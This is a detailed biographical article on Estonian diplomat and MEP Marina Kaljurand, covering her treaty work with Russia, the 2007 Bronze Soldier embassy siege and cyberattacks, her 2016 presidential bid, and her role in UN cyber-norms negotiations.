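# Marina Kaljurand: Estonian diplomat, foreign minister and Member of the European Parliament

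## Legal training and the foreign service, 1986–2014

Marina Kaljurand is an Estonian lawyer and former diplomat who has been a Member of the European Parliament since July 2019. She won a second term in 2024 for the Estonian Social Democratic Party, which belongs to the centre-left Socialists and Democrats group. In 2026 she is one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on changes to EU data law. Earlier she was ambassador to six countries, foreign minister from July 2015 to September 2016, and a candidate for the Estonian presidency in 2016. From 2017 to 2019 she chaired the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, an international group of experts that proposed rules for how states should behave online.

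Kaljurand was born in 1962 in Tallinn, then the capital of a Soviet republic. The Soviet Union had annexed Estonia in 1940, lost it to Nazi Germany in 1941 and retaken it in 1944. Estonia describes its independence in August 1991 as "restored" because it holds that the state founded in 1918 never legally ceased to exist and that Soviet rule was an occupation. Many Western governments had refused to recognise the annexation for the same reason. Russia rejects this account, and much of Kaljurand's work up to 2008 concerned the disagreement in some form.

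After independence, the Russian army stayed in Estonia until 1994, and a large Russian-speaking population remained. Ethnic Russians make up about a quarter of the country's 1.3 million people, according to *Estonian Foreign Minister Cautious but Calm on Relations With Russia* (Naylor, 2015). Kaljurand, whose father was Latvian, describes herself in *Neighbors and Principles* (Kaljurand, 2017) as "a fourth-generation Russian living in Estonia".

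Kaljurand earned her law degree at Tartu State University in 1986, when Estonia was still under Soviet law. In 1991 she joined the foreign ministry, starting in its press and information department. In 1992, the year she turned thirty, she graduated from the Estonian School of Diplomacy and took charge of the ministry's international treaties office. The fullest dated record of her early posts is *New Estonian Ambassador To The United States Presents Her Credentials* (2011), a text from the Estonian embassy in Washington published in the Estonian-American newspaper Vaba Eesti Sõna.

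Quick promotion was in keeping with the time. Mart Laar, prime minister from 1992 to 1994, recalled in the Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Estonia's Way into the European Union* (2009) that his government closed a third of the ministries and laid off many Soviet-era officials, which made room for younger people in government. Kaljurand had a Soviet degree but soon trained in the West. In 1995 she completed a master's in international law and diplomacy at the Fletcher School of Tufts University, near Boston, on a US government Fulbright scholarship. She also took shorter courses in Finland, Britain and Pittsburgh.

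### Treaties with Russia and the European Union

From 1992 to 1994 Kaljurand served as legal expert in the government delegation negotiating the withdrawal of Russian troops. In 1992 this was the treaty Estonia needed most urgently, but it had very little to bargain with. Laar put its forces in the summer of 1992 at fewer than 1,000 men with a few hundred automatic weapons. The talks had to settle when the Russian troops would leave, the terms on which they could stay until then, and the position of the retired Soviet officers living in Estonia, whose rights Moscow tied to the withdrawal. Presidents Lennart Meri and Boris Yeltsin signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 July 1994. One set 31 August as the final date for the troops to leave, and the other gave the military pensioners social guarantees.

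It is hard to tell how much of this was Kaljurand's doing. The biography in Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Marina Kaljurand* credits her with "an important role as expert and negotiator". Nearly the same words appear in Vaba Eesti Sõna's *Marina Kaljurand and Toomas Hendrik Ilves on July 15, 2015* (2015), so both probably come from one official text. She was a lawyer in her early thirties, so "legal expert" is a plainer and probably more accurate description.

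The border talks took much longer. Kaljurand sat in that delegation from 1995 to 2005. Her main jobs in those years were adviser at the embassy in Helsinki from 1996 to 1999, then head of the ministry's legal department, and from 2001 undersecretary for legal and consular affairs. The talks were difficult because Soviet Russia, when it recognised Estonia in the 1920 Treaty of Tartu, had accepted a border further east than the line Soviet administrators later drew. Estonia agreed in the 1990s to accept the Soviet line with small adjustments. A separate agreement divided the waters of Narva Bay and the Gulf of Finland.

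Estonia and Russia signed both border agreements in Moscow on 18 May 2005. The Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, ratified them in June and added a preamble to the ratification law that referred to the 1920 Treaty of Tartu. Estonians saw the reference as protecting their claim that their state had existed continuously since 1918, but the Russian government saw it as an opening for territorial demands. The Baltic Times' *Russia takes signature off border treaty* (2005) reported that on 6 September the Russian foreign ministry gave Estonia's chargé d'affaires a note saying that Russia did not intend to take part in either agreement. The dispute over the preamble blocked agreements that had taken ten years to draft, although nobody had reopened the question of where the border ran. Kaljurand tried again to get the treaty ratified when she was foreign minister.

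Estonia negotiated the terms of its European Union membership subject by subject between 1998 and 2002. Kaljurand headed the Estonian legal working group that helped turn the results into a treaty, according to a biography by the e-Governance Academy, an Estonian foundation that advises governments on digital administration. Concessions won in the talks had no force until they were written into the treaty or its annexes. One gave Estonia extra years to open its electricity market, because its power stations burned local oil shale and could not compete immediately. The treaty covered ten joining countries, so the drafting also had to fit a common text. Estonia became a member on 1 May 2004, and Kaljurand later wrote the chapter on preparing the treaty for the foreign ministry's history of the accession.

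### Six ambassadorships

Sources disagree about the dates of Kaljurand's ambassadorships, especially her posting to Russia, which ran from 2005 to 2008. The embassy's text gives those years, and Naylor also puts the end of the posting in 2008. The newspaper's note at the foot of her own 2017 article gives 2007 to 2011, although the article opens with her arrival in Moscow in 2005. The note's dates match those usually given for her ambassadorship to Kazakhstan, so someone probably copied the wrong line of a list.

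| Country | Years | Where Kaljurand lived |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 2004–2006 | Tallinn, then Moscow |
| Russia | 2005–2008 | Moscow |
| Kazakhstan | 2007–2011 | Tallinn from 2008 |
| United States | 2011–2014 | Washington |
| Mexico | 2011–2014 | Washington |
| Canada | 2011–2013 | Washington |

Small foreign services often assign one ambassador to several countries, and Kaljurand was a non-resident ambassador to both Israel and Kazakhstan. She took over Israel from Jüri Seilenthal, who had also covered it from Tallinn (United Nations Office at Geneva, *Presentation of Credentials*, 2009). She was still undersecretary for legal affairs at the time, and she kept the accreditation to Israel for a while after moving to Moscow. The start year for Kazakhstan is the least certain date in the table.

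### Moscow, spring 2007

The border treaty had already failed when Kaljurand reached Moscow, and by her account relations were poor from the start. They collapsed in April 2007 over the Bronze Soldier, a Soviet war memorial in the centre of Tallinn. Many Estonians saw it as a monument to occupation, while Russians saw it as a tribute to those who had fought the Nazis. The Estonian authorities planned to move the statue, and the remains of the soldiers buried under it, to a military cemetery. On the night of 26 April, protests turned into rioting and looting. Workers removed the statue on 27 April and put it up again at the cemetery three days later. One person died in the unrest and 153 were injured, according to *Estonia shuts consulate in Moscow*, a BBC report archived by News Sniffer.

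In Moscow, members of Nashi ("Ours") and Young Russia, two youth movements loyal to the Kremlin, surrounded the Estonian embassy for about a week. Embassy staff told the German broadcaster DW that on 1 May demonstrators broke through the outer of two fences, and that one man climbed the inner one, cut down the Estonian flag and began slicing it up. Police caught him and returned the pieces. The leader of Young Russia denied that the men belonged to his organisation.

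The worst day was 2 May. Kaljurand had called a press conference at the offices of the weekly *Argumenty i Fakty* to demand better protection, and activists forced their way in. Early reports disagree about who sprayed gas. *Crisis briefs* (The Baltic Times, 2007) carried a foreign ministry spokeswoman's claim that attackers had sprayed something like tear gas into the ambassador's face. Kaljurand herself told reporters that her bodyguards had used the gas and that "nobody got through to me" (*Dispute over Soviet war memorial heats up*, Southeast Missourian). In the Reuters report *NATO accuses Russians of Estonia intimidation*, Brunnstrom also writes that the guards sprayed it, shortly before she arrived. Her account is more credible than her ministry's because it is first-hand and less dramatic. When she wrote in 2017 that she had been "physically attacked", she was describing a failed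 attempt.

The press conference went ahead an hour late, after police had dragged the protesters out. Estonia closed the consular section the same day. DW's *Estonia-Russia Row* quotes Kaljurand telling journalists that there would be no visas "until the situation is normalized around the embassy". This was one of the few ways a blockaded embassy could apply pressure, since it affected Russians who wanted to travel.

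Getting the Estonian case across to the Russian public was harder. In *Under siege*, an interview with the Estonian public broadcaster's ERR News ten years after the events, Kaljurand said that no Russian television channel ever let her speak live and that the few interviews she recorded were distorted. One radio station, Ekho Moskvy, put her on air. Posters with her photograph went up across central Moscow, declaring the "ambassador of a fascist country" wanted. She believed the authorities feared hearing the Estonian position from someone whose mother tongue was Russian. She was guessing at their motives, but an ambassador of Russian descent was an awkward target for a campaign about Estonian fascism. She said people in the street were friendly, and some told her they were embarrassed.

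The siege ended on 3 May. The youth groups said they stopped because the ambassador had left the country, and Young Russia called her departure a "significant victory", according to The Baltic Times' *Diplomatic battle rages on over Bronze Soldier* (2007). The same report cites a different explanation from the *Financial Times*, that Germany, mediating at Estonia's request, had asked the Russians to clear the protest. Germany held the EU's rotating presidency, and its ambassador had delivered a formal protest on behalf of the whole Union the evening before. Kaljurand credits the pressure from the EU and NATO. These accounts seem broadly compatible, since her departure let the groups end the siege without admitting they had been told to.

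In May 2007 Kaljurand said that the siege of the Estonian embassy in Moscow had at least the "tacit support" of the authorities. By 2017 she was saying that the Kremlin had "supported and orchestrated" it. She argued that no group of young people could besiege an embassy in Moscow without official backing, that the authorities could have stopped the siege in minutes, and that some of its leaders later got high government jobs. This makes it almost certain that the authorities tolerated the siege and plausible that they directed it, but it does not prove that they ordered it. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations obliges the host state to protect embassies and diplomats, so Russia breached it by standing aside, whoever planned the protest. Marko Mihkelson, who chaired the Riigikogu's EU affairs committee, made the same complaint to Finland's foreign minister, saying that Russia seemed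 to have suspended the convention, according to the Riigikogu's *Mikser and Mihkelson met with Finnish Foreign Minister*.

The cyberattacks on Estonia began at the same time as the siege and continued for two weeks after it ended. In waves from 27 April to about 18 May, attackers used distributed denial of service, flooding websites with so many requests that the sites stopped responding. They also defaced some pages. Their targets included the president's office, parliament, ministries, newspapers and the largest banks. The attacks did little lasting damage, but Estonians already did most of their banking online and at times could not reach their accounts. Estonia was the first country to face a campaign against so many of its national institutions at once, although Kaljurand has called it the first to suffer cyberattacks, which is too broad.

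Responsibility for the cyberattacks is much less clear than for the siege. The Estonian foreign ministry said the attacks came from Russian government IP addresses, The Baltic Times reported, and foreign minister Urmas Paet declared the whole EU under attack. But an IP address identifies a machine, not the person controlling it, and much of the traffic came from hijacked computers in many countries. In September 2007 the defence minister, Jaak Aaviksoo, conceded that he could not say for certain that the Kremlin or any Russian agency had run the operation. The only person convicted was a student in Estonia, whom a court fined in 2008 for attacking the website of the prime minister's party. The timing suggests that Russian sympathisers were responsible, but the public evidence does not establish more than that.

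The siege broke rules that every government had accepted, and Kaljurand could quote the relevant articles to the Russians. No such agreed text covered the attacks on the networks, and she later spent years working on which rules applied to them. At the time, she went back to work in Moscow and stayed until 2008. She later told Naylor that the incident had taken up a week or two of the posting, though it did lasting harm to trade and to the transit of Russian goods through Estonia.

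### The OECD and Washington

Back in Tallinn in 2008, Kaljurand became undersecretary for external economic and development affairs, which also made her Estonia's chief negotiator for joining the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based group of industrialised democracies. She took over a process that had begun in May 2007, when the OECD decided to open talks with Estonia, Slovenia, Israel, Chile and Russia. Another undersecretary, Mart Laanemäe, had been coordinating the Estonian effort, according to a US diplomatic cable from early 2008 reposted in Scoop's *Cablegate*. Unlike Slovenia, Israel and Chile, Estonia had nobody stationed at the OECD and ran the talks from Tallinn through its embassy in France.

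Joining the OECD involves less bargaining and more examination than joining the EU. The candidate states its position on each of the organisation's legal instruments, and committees of existing members then check how closely its policies match their own. A chief negotiator therefore spends much of the time getting answers, and sometimes changes in the law, from other ministries at home. Eighteen committees reviewed Estonia between 2007 and 2009, by the OECD's count. Estonia was invited to join on 27 May 2010 and became a member on 9 December, according to the chronology in the Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Estonia in the OECD*. It was the first former Soviet republic to join, according to The Baltic Times' *Estonia joins OECD*. Russia, which began the accession process in the same round, never joined.

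Kaljurand became the first woman to represent Estonia in Washington when she presented her credentials to Barack Obama on 9 September 2011. The embassy also covered Mexico and Canada. She presented her credentials in Ottawa on 1 December (Governor General of Canada, *Presentation of Credentials*, 2011). She gave up the Canadian post in 2013, when Estonia sent its first resident ambassador to Canada.

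Obama told Kaljurand at the White House that US-Estonian relations were very good, and for two years little disturbed them. After Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, the question for any Estonian ambassador in Washington was how far Estonia could rely on the American promise to defend a NATO ally on Russia's border. In April the United States sent about 150 paratroopers to Estonia. Kaljurand's posting ended in August, according to the database EveryPolitician, a few days before Obama repeated the promise publicly in Tallinn. She returned to Estonia as undersecretary for political affairs and that same year became the country's member of the UN Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which was negotiating how states should behave in cyberspace.

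## Foreign minister and presidential candidate, 2015–2016

Kaljurand was still undersecretary for political affairs when the foreign minister, Keit Pentus-Rosimannus, resigned on 1 July 2015. A court had made Pentus-Rosimannus partly liable for the debts of her father's bankrupt haulage company, according to Postimees' *Marina Kaljurand sworn in as new foreign minister of Estonia*. The post belonged to prime minister Taavi Rõivas's centre-right Reform Party, which governed with the Social Democrats (SDE) and the conservative Pro Patria and Res Publica Union (IRL). ERR News' *Who will be next foreign minister?* named Urmas Paet, who had held the post for nine years, as the favourite, but he would have had to give up his seat in the European Parliament to take it.

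Kaljurand's name had come up for foreign minister in 2014, but Reform chose Pentus-Rosimannus, probably because Kaljurand belonged to no party. Eiki Berg, a professor of international relations at Tartu, told Vaba Eesti Sõna that Reform wanted to hand out ministries by party rank. By July 2015 the government was unpopular, and replacing Pentus-Rosimannus with a man would have left only one woman in the cabinet. Vaba Eesti Sõna added that Kaljurand could speak for the country's ethnic minorities. When journalists asked whether she would join Reform, she answered "Give me time". President Toomas Hendrik Ilves appointed her on 15 July, and she took the oath in the Riigikogu the next day. She stayed independent until she joined SDE in 2018.

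### At the ministry

The border treaty with Russia was the oldest unresolved issue Kaljurand inherited as minister. After the 2005 agreements failed, the two countries' foreign ministers signed a new version in February 2014. It kept essentially the same border and added a statement that neither country had territorial claims on the other, which was meant to prevent another dispute like the one over the preamble. The ratification bill passed its first reading in the Riigikogu in late November 2015. A treaty that changes the border needs the votes of two-thirds of all members, or 68, and the coalition had 59 seats, so it needed opposition votes. The bill went no further while Kaljurand was minister, and Russia did not ratify the treaty either.

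Within days, Kaljurand was publicly disagreeing with the justice minister, Urmas Reinsalu of IRL, who had signed a memorandum with his Latvian and Lithuanian counterparts on seeking compensation from Russia for the Soviet occupation. In December she said that neither her ministry nor the government intended to take any practical steps. This largely settled the matter, since a claim against another state would normally go through the foreign ministry. Estonia's official view of the occupation did not change.

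The same month, the television programme *Pealtnägija* reported that Russian military aircraft had flown near Estonia's borders 266 times in 2015 with their transponders off. Transponders identify aircraft to air traffic control, and most civilian radars cannot detect a plane without one. Kaljurand called the flights a threat to all air traffic over the Baltic Sea. She said she raised them at every meeting with the Russian ambassador, who always promised to inform Moscow but never gave a logical explanation.

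She used such incidents to argue for a larger NATO presence. When Russia complained that the alliance's exercises were provocative, Kaljurand replied that NATO was practising the defence of its own territory, while Russian exercises simulated invasions of neighbouring countries and nuclear strikes on NATO members. At the Warsaw summit in July 2016, NATO leaders agreed to station a multinational battalion in Poland and each of the three Baltic states. Estonia had wanted this for years. It was the most important decision for the country's security during her term, though heads of government made it and many people had worked towards it.

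### How Estonia elects a president

Estonia elects its president indirectly. Under the Riigikogu's *President of the Republic Election Act* (2013), the version in force in 2016, parliament voted first, by secret ballot. A candidate needed 21 members to nominate them and 68 votes to win. If nobody reached 68, members made new nominations and voted again the next day. If that vote also failed, the top two candidates went to a third round that afternoon, where the winner still needed 68 votes.

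After a third failure the election moved to the electoral college. In 2016 the college had 335 members, of whom 101 were members of the Riigikogu and 234 represented local councils. Most councils sent one person, and the largest could send ten. The two finalists from parliament went onto the ballot automatically, and any 21 electors could nominate another candidate. The college had two rounds, the second between the top two candidates, and the winner needed a majority of the electors taking part. If the college also failed to elect a president, the Riigikogu had to start again within 14 days.

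Toomla (2016), in *Presidendivalimised*, traces this arrangement to a single day, 7 February 1992, in the assembly that wrote the constitution. The day before, the assembly had rejected a popular vote by 21 to 13 and agreed that a simple plurality in the Riigikogu would be enough in the third round. Then Liia Hänni suggested that a president should have broader support and pointed to Hungary's two-thirds rule. Peet Kask objected to easing the requirement in the last round, because a governing majority could wait for that round and elect its own candidate. Vello Salum proposed requiring two-thirds in every round, with electors as the fallback. A few hours later, 26 of the 29 members present voted for the two-thirds rule.

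Another reason Estonia has no popular vote for president, according to OSW, a Warsaw research institute, is that Estonians fear a disciplined Russian minority would decide the result. That is too sweeping, because many Estonians have wanted a direct election since the 1990s, as Köker (2019) points out in *The effects of majority requirements, selectorate composition and uncertainty*.

The election law's weak point was that blank ballots raised the number of votes needed for a majority. When the Riigikogu debated the law in 1996, Hänni explained that anyone who put a paper in the box had taken part, whether or not they had marked it. Another member asked what would happen if the election kept failing to produce a president. The justice minister, Paul Varul, said the law would have to change, or people would wonder whether Estonians could keep a state at all. The electoral college chose a president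 in each of the next three elections, twice by very narrow margins, and in 2011 the Riigikogu elected one without it.

### The favourite in the polls

By the end of 2015 Kaljurand was the public's first choice for president, although she had not said she would run. In a December poll by TNS Emor she had 20.3 per cent, ahead of the Centre Party's Edgar Savisaar on 12.6 and Siim Kallas on 10.6. Kallas, Reform's honorary chairman and a former prime minister and EU commissioner, declared his candidacy on 28 March 2016. In a poll that month he had 10 per cent and Kaljurand 31, according to Vaba Eesti Sõna's *Poll* (2016).

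In April, Martin Helme, who led the parliamentary group of the Conservative People's Party (EKRE), a nationalist party then in opposition, said Kaljurand's candidacy would be a problem partly because of the Reform Party's political games and partly because she was Russian. She replied, as quoted in ERR News' *Kaljurand* (2016), "Yes, I'm Russian, I'm an Estonian citizen and an Estonian patriot", and added that she had defended the country as ambassador in Moscow in 2007. President Ilves called Helme's language vulgar and said that only a person and their acts mattered. Helme responded by asking why anyone was surprised that a nationalist party cared about nationality, and said it ought to be self-evident that Estonia's president should be an Estonian.

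The law has no such requirement. A candidate must be at least 40 and an "Estonian citizen by birth". Because Estonia claims unbroken statehood, citizenship passes down from the people who had it before 1940, whatever their ethnicity. People who moved to Estonia under Soviet rule generally had to apply for naturalisation, and naturalised citizens cannot stand for president.

EKRE politicians nevertheless hinted that Kaljurand's Russian and Latvian parentage might disqualify her, according to Baltic Worlds' *(Finally) breaking the deadlock* (2016). At her request, the interior ministry confirmed that she was a citizen by birth. The Baltic Times' *Ministry submits evidence of Kaljurand being Estonian citizen by birth* reports that her mother's parents had lived in a village near Narva that became Estonian territory under the 1920 Treaty of Tartu, and that the ministry relied on the 1922 citizenship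 law. This settled the legal question, so Helme's preference about the president's ethnicity had no legal basis.

### Reform chooses Kallas

The Reform Party now had two candidates and did not want to choose between them. Eiki Nestor, the SDE politician who was then speaker of the Riigikogu, described this in Daily Baltic's *Party infighting sent Estonia's 2016 presidential election back to parliament* (2026). He said the head of Reform's parliamentary group told the other parties that Reform had two good candidates and asked which they preferred. According to Nestor, it was clear from about the end of May that the Riigikogu would fail to elect a president, and nobody seriously looked for a candidate who could get the required 68 votes.

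In late July Kaljurand wrote to Reform's leadership to propose a compromise. Kallas would be the candidate in the Riigikogu, and if the vote there failed, she would ask Reform and other parties to support her in the electoral college. The plan was sensible because a candidate with cross-party appeal had better chances in the college, but Reform would have had to drop Kallas, its honorary chairman, halfway through the election. After the Riigikogu rounds failed at the end of August, Rõivas quickly got the party to stay with Kallas.

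Kaljurand resigned on 9 September and announced that she would run anyway. Ilves released her from office on 12 September and appointed Jürgen Ligi in her place. In a TNS Emor poll from early September, 40 per cent of respondents wanted her as president and 18 per cent wanted Kallas.

She then had to find 21 electors to nominate her. She got 26, of whom 22 were local representatives and four were SDE members of the Riigikogu. Köker calls this a novelty because earlier hopefuls had waited for a party to back them, while Kaljurand collected support herself. One local representative from EKRE, Raimond Danilov, also backed her, and the party's leader, Mart Helme, demanded that he leave the party.

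The full results were as follows.

| Candidate | Main backers | Riigikogu, 29 Aug | Riigikogu, 30 Aug (2nd round) | Riigikogu, 30 Aug (3rd round) | College, 24 Sept (1st round) | College, 24 Sept (2nd round) | Riigikogu, 3 Oct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiki Nestor | SDE, Reform | 40 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Mailis Reps | Centre | 26 | 32 | 26 | 79 | – | – |
| Allar Jõks | IRL, Free Party | 25 | 21 | – | 83 | 134 | – |
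| Siim Kallas | Reform, SDE (in the Riigikogu) | – | 45 | 42 | 81 | 138 | – |
| Marina Kaljurand | No party | – | – | – | 75 | – | – |
| Mart Helme | EKRE | – | – | – | 16 | – | – |
| Kersti Kaljulaid | All parties except EKRE | – | – | – | – | – | 81 |
| Blank or invalid | | 8 | 1 | 30 | 0 | 60 | 17 |
| Votes needed | | 68 | 68 | 68 | 168 | 167 | 68 |

Kaljurand came fourth and was eliminated. In the second round, 57 electors cast blank ballots and three spoiled theirs, so Kallas fell 29 votes short. He would have become president if blank and spoiled ballots had not counted, because his 138 votes were a majority of the 272 valid ones. Toomla recommends excluding such ballots from the count.

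Kallas, Jõks and Kaljurand all refused to run again, and Kaljurand said she did not regret giving up the ministry (The Baltic Times' *Estonia* (2016)). On 27 September the Riigikogu's council of elders, a body of parliamentary leaders, proposed Kersti Kaljulaid, Estonia's member of the European Court of Auditors, who had taken no part in the campaign. She was the only candidate on 3 October and became the first woman to win the Estonian presidency. The electoral college still exists, but the Riigikogu did not need it in September 2026, when it elected Ülle Madise in the first round with 71 votes, according to Valimised.ee's *Election of the President of the Republic*.

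### Why Kaljurand came fourth

In *This mess we're in*, an analysis written for ERR News that week, Cavegn suggests that her defeat may have been an accident. Surveys of the electors had shown her level with Kallas as a first choice and far ahead of him as a second. Cavegn argues that many electors expected to vote for her in the second round, so they used the first to give their own party's candidate a respectable result. Too many did this for her to reach the second round.

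The margin was small enough for this, since seven more votes would have put her through. ERR News' *ERR poll*, taken less than a week before the vote, is also consistent with it. The poll found 69 electors for Kaljurand, 68 for Kallas, 61 for Reps, 58 for Jõks and 10 for Helme, with 64 giving no preference. On the day, Kaljurand received six more votes than in the poll, while Jõks received 25 more and Reps 18 more. She had roughly kept her support, but most of the undeclared electors did not vote for her.

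But the accident theory doesn't fully explain the result. In the same poll, only about a fifth of the electors named Kaljurand as their first choice, half her share among the public, before anyone could have miscalculated. The difference has more to do with who the electors were. By Köker's count, 63 belonged to Reform, 57 to Centre, 45 to SDE and 40 to IRL. Reform and Centre had their own candidates, and SDE, split between Kallas and Kaljurand, let its electors vote as they liked. Because the ballot was secret, electors did not have to explain to voters at home why they had passed over the most popular candidate.

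That left the 110 electors from local lists and small parties, the obvious ones for an independent to win over, but Jõks had a better claim to their support. ERR News' *Second round* attributed his unexpectedly high vote partly to electors without a party, who remembered his work for the recognition of independent lists in elections. IRL and the Free Party had only 48 electors between them, so at least 35 of his 83 votes came from outside those parties. His appeal to electors without a party seems the most concrete explanation for Kaljurand missing the second round.

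Her connection with Reform probably hurt her too. Cavegn writes that the other parties regarded her as tainted because Reform had made her a minister, even though Reform had since dropped her. He gives this as the reason nobody considered her for the cross-party nomination afterwards, but it may also have put off some electors. He also notes that Kaljulaid, whom the parties accepted as non-partisan, had once belonged to a forerunner of IRL.

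It is impossible to say whether her ethnicity lost her votes in the electoral college. Baltic Worlds concluded that EKRE's campaign had no effect on her public standing, and the polls support this, but electors who objected to a Russian president could vote against her without telling anyone. It is also uncertain whether she would have won a second round. She would have needed about 90 more votes than she got in the first, and Kallas, who did advance, gained only 57.

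## Rules for states in cyberspace, 2014–2019

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other and lets a state defend itself against an armed attack. Governments wrote those rules with armies in mind, and most cyberattacks do far less damage than an army. The 2007 attacks on Estonia blocked websites and killed nobody. From 2014, Kaljurand worked on which rules such an attack breaks, how the victim may lawfully respond, and whether existing international law is enough to answer those two questions.

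Russia first raised the subject at the UN in 1998 and has wanted a new international instrument ever since. Russia and China proposed a code of conduct in 2011, and did so again in 2015 with four Central Asian states. Western governments held that existing law was sufficient and only needed to be applied. According to *The Evolution of the UN Group of Governmental Experts on Cyber Issues* (Tiirmaa-Klaar, 2021), they feared that a new treaty would legitimise censorship.

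Estonia took the Western side, and Kaljurand gave its reasons in a chapter for Osula and Rõigas's *International Cyber Norms* (2016). She argued that states apply international law every day without agreed definitions of sovereignty or armed conflict, so they could also apply it to computer networks without them. She did not rule out new rules, but she wanted governments first to decide on the outcome they sought, then check whether existing law could achieve it, and then ask whether a political commitment would work as well as a treaty. She considered negotiations on the Russian-Chinese code premature.

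### The 2014–2015 expert group

The GGE that Kaljurand joined in 2014 was the fourth on the subject. The first, in 2004–2005, failed to agree on a report, and the second produced a short one in 2010. In 2013 the third agreed that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to what states do in cyberspace, and the fourth had to explain how it applies.

The group's 20 members were the five permanent members of the Security Council, which had seats in every round, and Belarus, Brazil, Colombia, Egypt, Estonia, Germany, Ghana, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Malaysia, Mexico, Pakistan, South Korea and Spain. The experts met for four separate weeks between July 2014 and June 2015. They worked by consensus, so any one of them could block a sentence or the whole report. Tiirmaa-Klaar, who later held Estonia's seat, credits the Brazilian chair, Carlos Perez, with settling difficult points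 in private talks between the experts.

Kaljurand submitted Estonia's proposals in September 2014. They drew on the experience of 2007 and covered the protection of critical infrastructure (especially banks), cooperation between national computer emergency response teams, and mutual help in a crisis. She chose practical subjects because she expected more disagreement about the law. All three appear in some form in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), but this does not show that they came from her. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report* describes much the same norms as ones the United States had wanted and got.

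The report recommended eleven voluntary norms. Under three of them, states should not damage other countries' critical infrastructure, should not harm their emergency response teams, and should not knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful cyber operations. The other eight ask states to:

- cooperate on security and stability;
- weigh all the evidence, including the difficulty of attribution, when an incident occurs;
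- help each other against criminals and terrorists;
- respect human rights online;
- protect their own critical infrastructure;
- answer requests for help from states under attack;
- keep hidden functions out of the products people buy;
- report software vulnerabilities responsibly.

The infrastructure norm covers only damage that a state causes "contrary to its obligations under international law". A government that shut down another country's power grid in peacetime would be an obvious case for the norm, but it could answer that its operation was lawful. Settling the dispute would then require answering legal questions that the group had left open.

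The territory norm would apply if, for example, attackers used rented servers in a third country against Estonian banks. Once Estonia had told that country's government about the attack, the government should not ignore it. This resembles the legal duty of due diligence. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines in its waters that had damaged British warships, because Albania must have known about them. The experts could not agree that the same duty binds states online, so they made it a voluntary norm.

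Under the norm on emergency response teams, states should neither attack the people who repair networks nor use their own teams to attack anyone. Estonia had proposed a similar protection for the teams' work.

The legal part of the report was harder to agree on. Kaljurand and her allies wanted the report to mention the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, and international humanitarian law, which limits what armies may do in war. Chinese experts have long argued that naming humanitarian law would legitimise the military use of cyberspace. Kaljurand thought it would deter such use, because states that accept prohibitions are less likely to start a conflict. She pointed to outer space, where "peaceful use" has come to mean non-aggressive use.

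In the end the report noted an "inherent right" of states to take measures recognised in the Charter, without specifying the right. It also listed the principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction without naming the body of law they come from. Kaljurand reads these passages as clear references to self-defence and humanitarian law. This is the natural reading, since Article 51 uses the words "inherent right". But the text was vague enough for governments that disagreed with her to accept it.

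In EU Cyber Direct's *Navigating Stability in Cyberspace*, an interview from about 2020, Kaljurand said the choice had been between a report that made little progress on the law and no report, and that she had supported the report. She still thought this was right, because two reports in a row had shown that cyberspace was "not a lawless jungle where the strong rule". According to the United Nations' *OEWG Zero Draft* (2021), the General Assembly agreed by consensus in December 2015, when Kaljurand was foreign minister, that all UN members should be guided by the second report.

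### Why the 2016–2017 talks failed

The next group had 25 members and a German chair, Karsten Geier. Kaljurand remained Estonia's expert, and after losing the presidential election she returned to the foreign ministry as a part-time adviser. The experts were still considering drafts on the last day, 23 June 2017, but "no consensus was reached on a final report", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts* (2017). Kaljurand said the group had made progress on everything except international law.

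According to ESIL's *The Codification of the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations*, they could not agree on paragraph 34 of the draft, which dealt with self-defence, humanitarian law and countermeasures. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a wronged state may take to make the wrongdoer stop, such as disabling the servers behind an attack. Countermeasures matter in cyberspace because most cyberattacks are too small to trigger the right of self-defence.

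In *Explanation of Position*, the American expert Markoff (2017) blamed "a few participants" who would not say that these bodies of law applied. She concluded that they believed their states were free to act in cyberspace without limits. She also argued that a report on the peaceful settlement of disputes had to cover how victims could lawfully respond, because the same law also limits their response.

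Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* reports that Cuba, Russia and China objected to the draft, and that Cuba was the only objector to publish its reasons. Cuba said the draft would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations and legitimise punitive action by any state that claimed to be a victim. Russia's expert, Andrey Krutskikh, had already said of the 2015 text that there was no general idea of what an "armed attack" by computer would be.

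The Cuban objection has some merit. Evidence about who carried out a cyberattack is often secret, so a powerful state could retaliate on little more than its own word. But states keep the right of self-defence even if a report omits it. Liis Vihul of the Estonian delegation points out in a Just Security article she co-wrote that the International Court of Justice has applied the right to any use of force, whatever the weapon. Markoff's view of the law was well supported, but her claim about what the objectors believed was a guess at their motives.

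Kaljurand traced the dispute to sovereignty. In PRISM's *An Interview with Marina Kaljurand, former Minister of Foreign Affairs of Estonia* (2017), she said that some countries treated their sovereignty as unlimited by international law, although every treaty a state joins limits it. She was also wary of very strict readings of sovereignty online. She wrote in 2016 that states might face thousands of breaches a day if a foreign presence in a network counted as a breach even when it did no damage.

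Tiirmaa-Klaar puts more weight on the collapse in relations between Washington and Moscow after Russia interfered in the 2016 US election. That probably made compromise harder, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the 2015 group reached consensus a year after Russia annexed Crimea.

Kaljurand did not expect the UN to agree on the law soon and thought that like-minded states, the EU and NATO would get results first. She was too pessimistic about the UN, where a new expert group and a parallel working group open to all members both reached consensus in 2021. The expert group's report mentioned humanitarian law by name.

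### The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace

"Maybe it's the time for the non-state actor community to make proposals," Kaljurand said after the talks failed, in a speech reported in *Former Estonian Minister of Foreign Affairs Marina Kaljurand on Cybersecurity Norms*. She was already chairing the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace (GCSC), which made such proposals. Two think tanks, The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies and the EastWest Institute, had launched it at the Munich Security Conference in February 2017.

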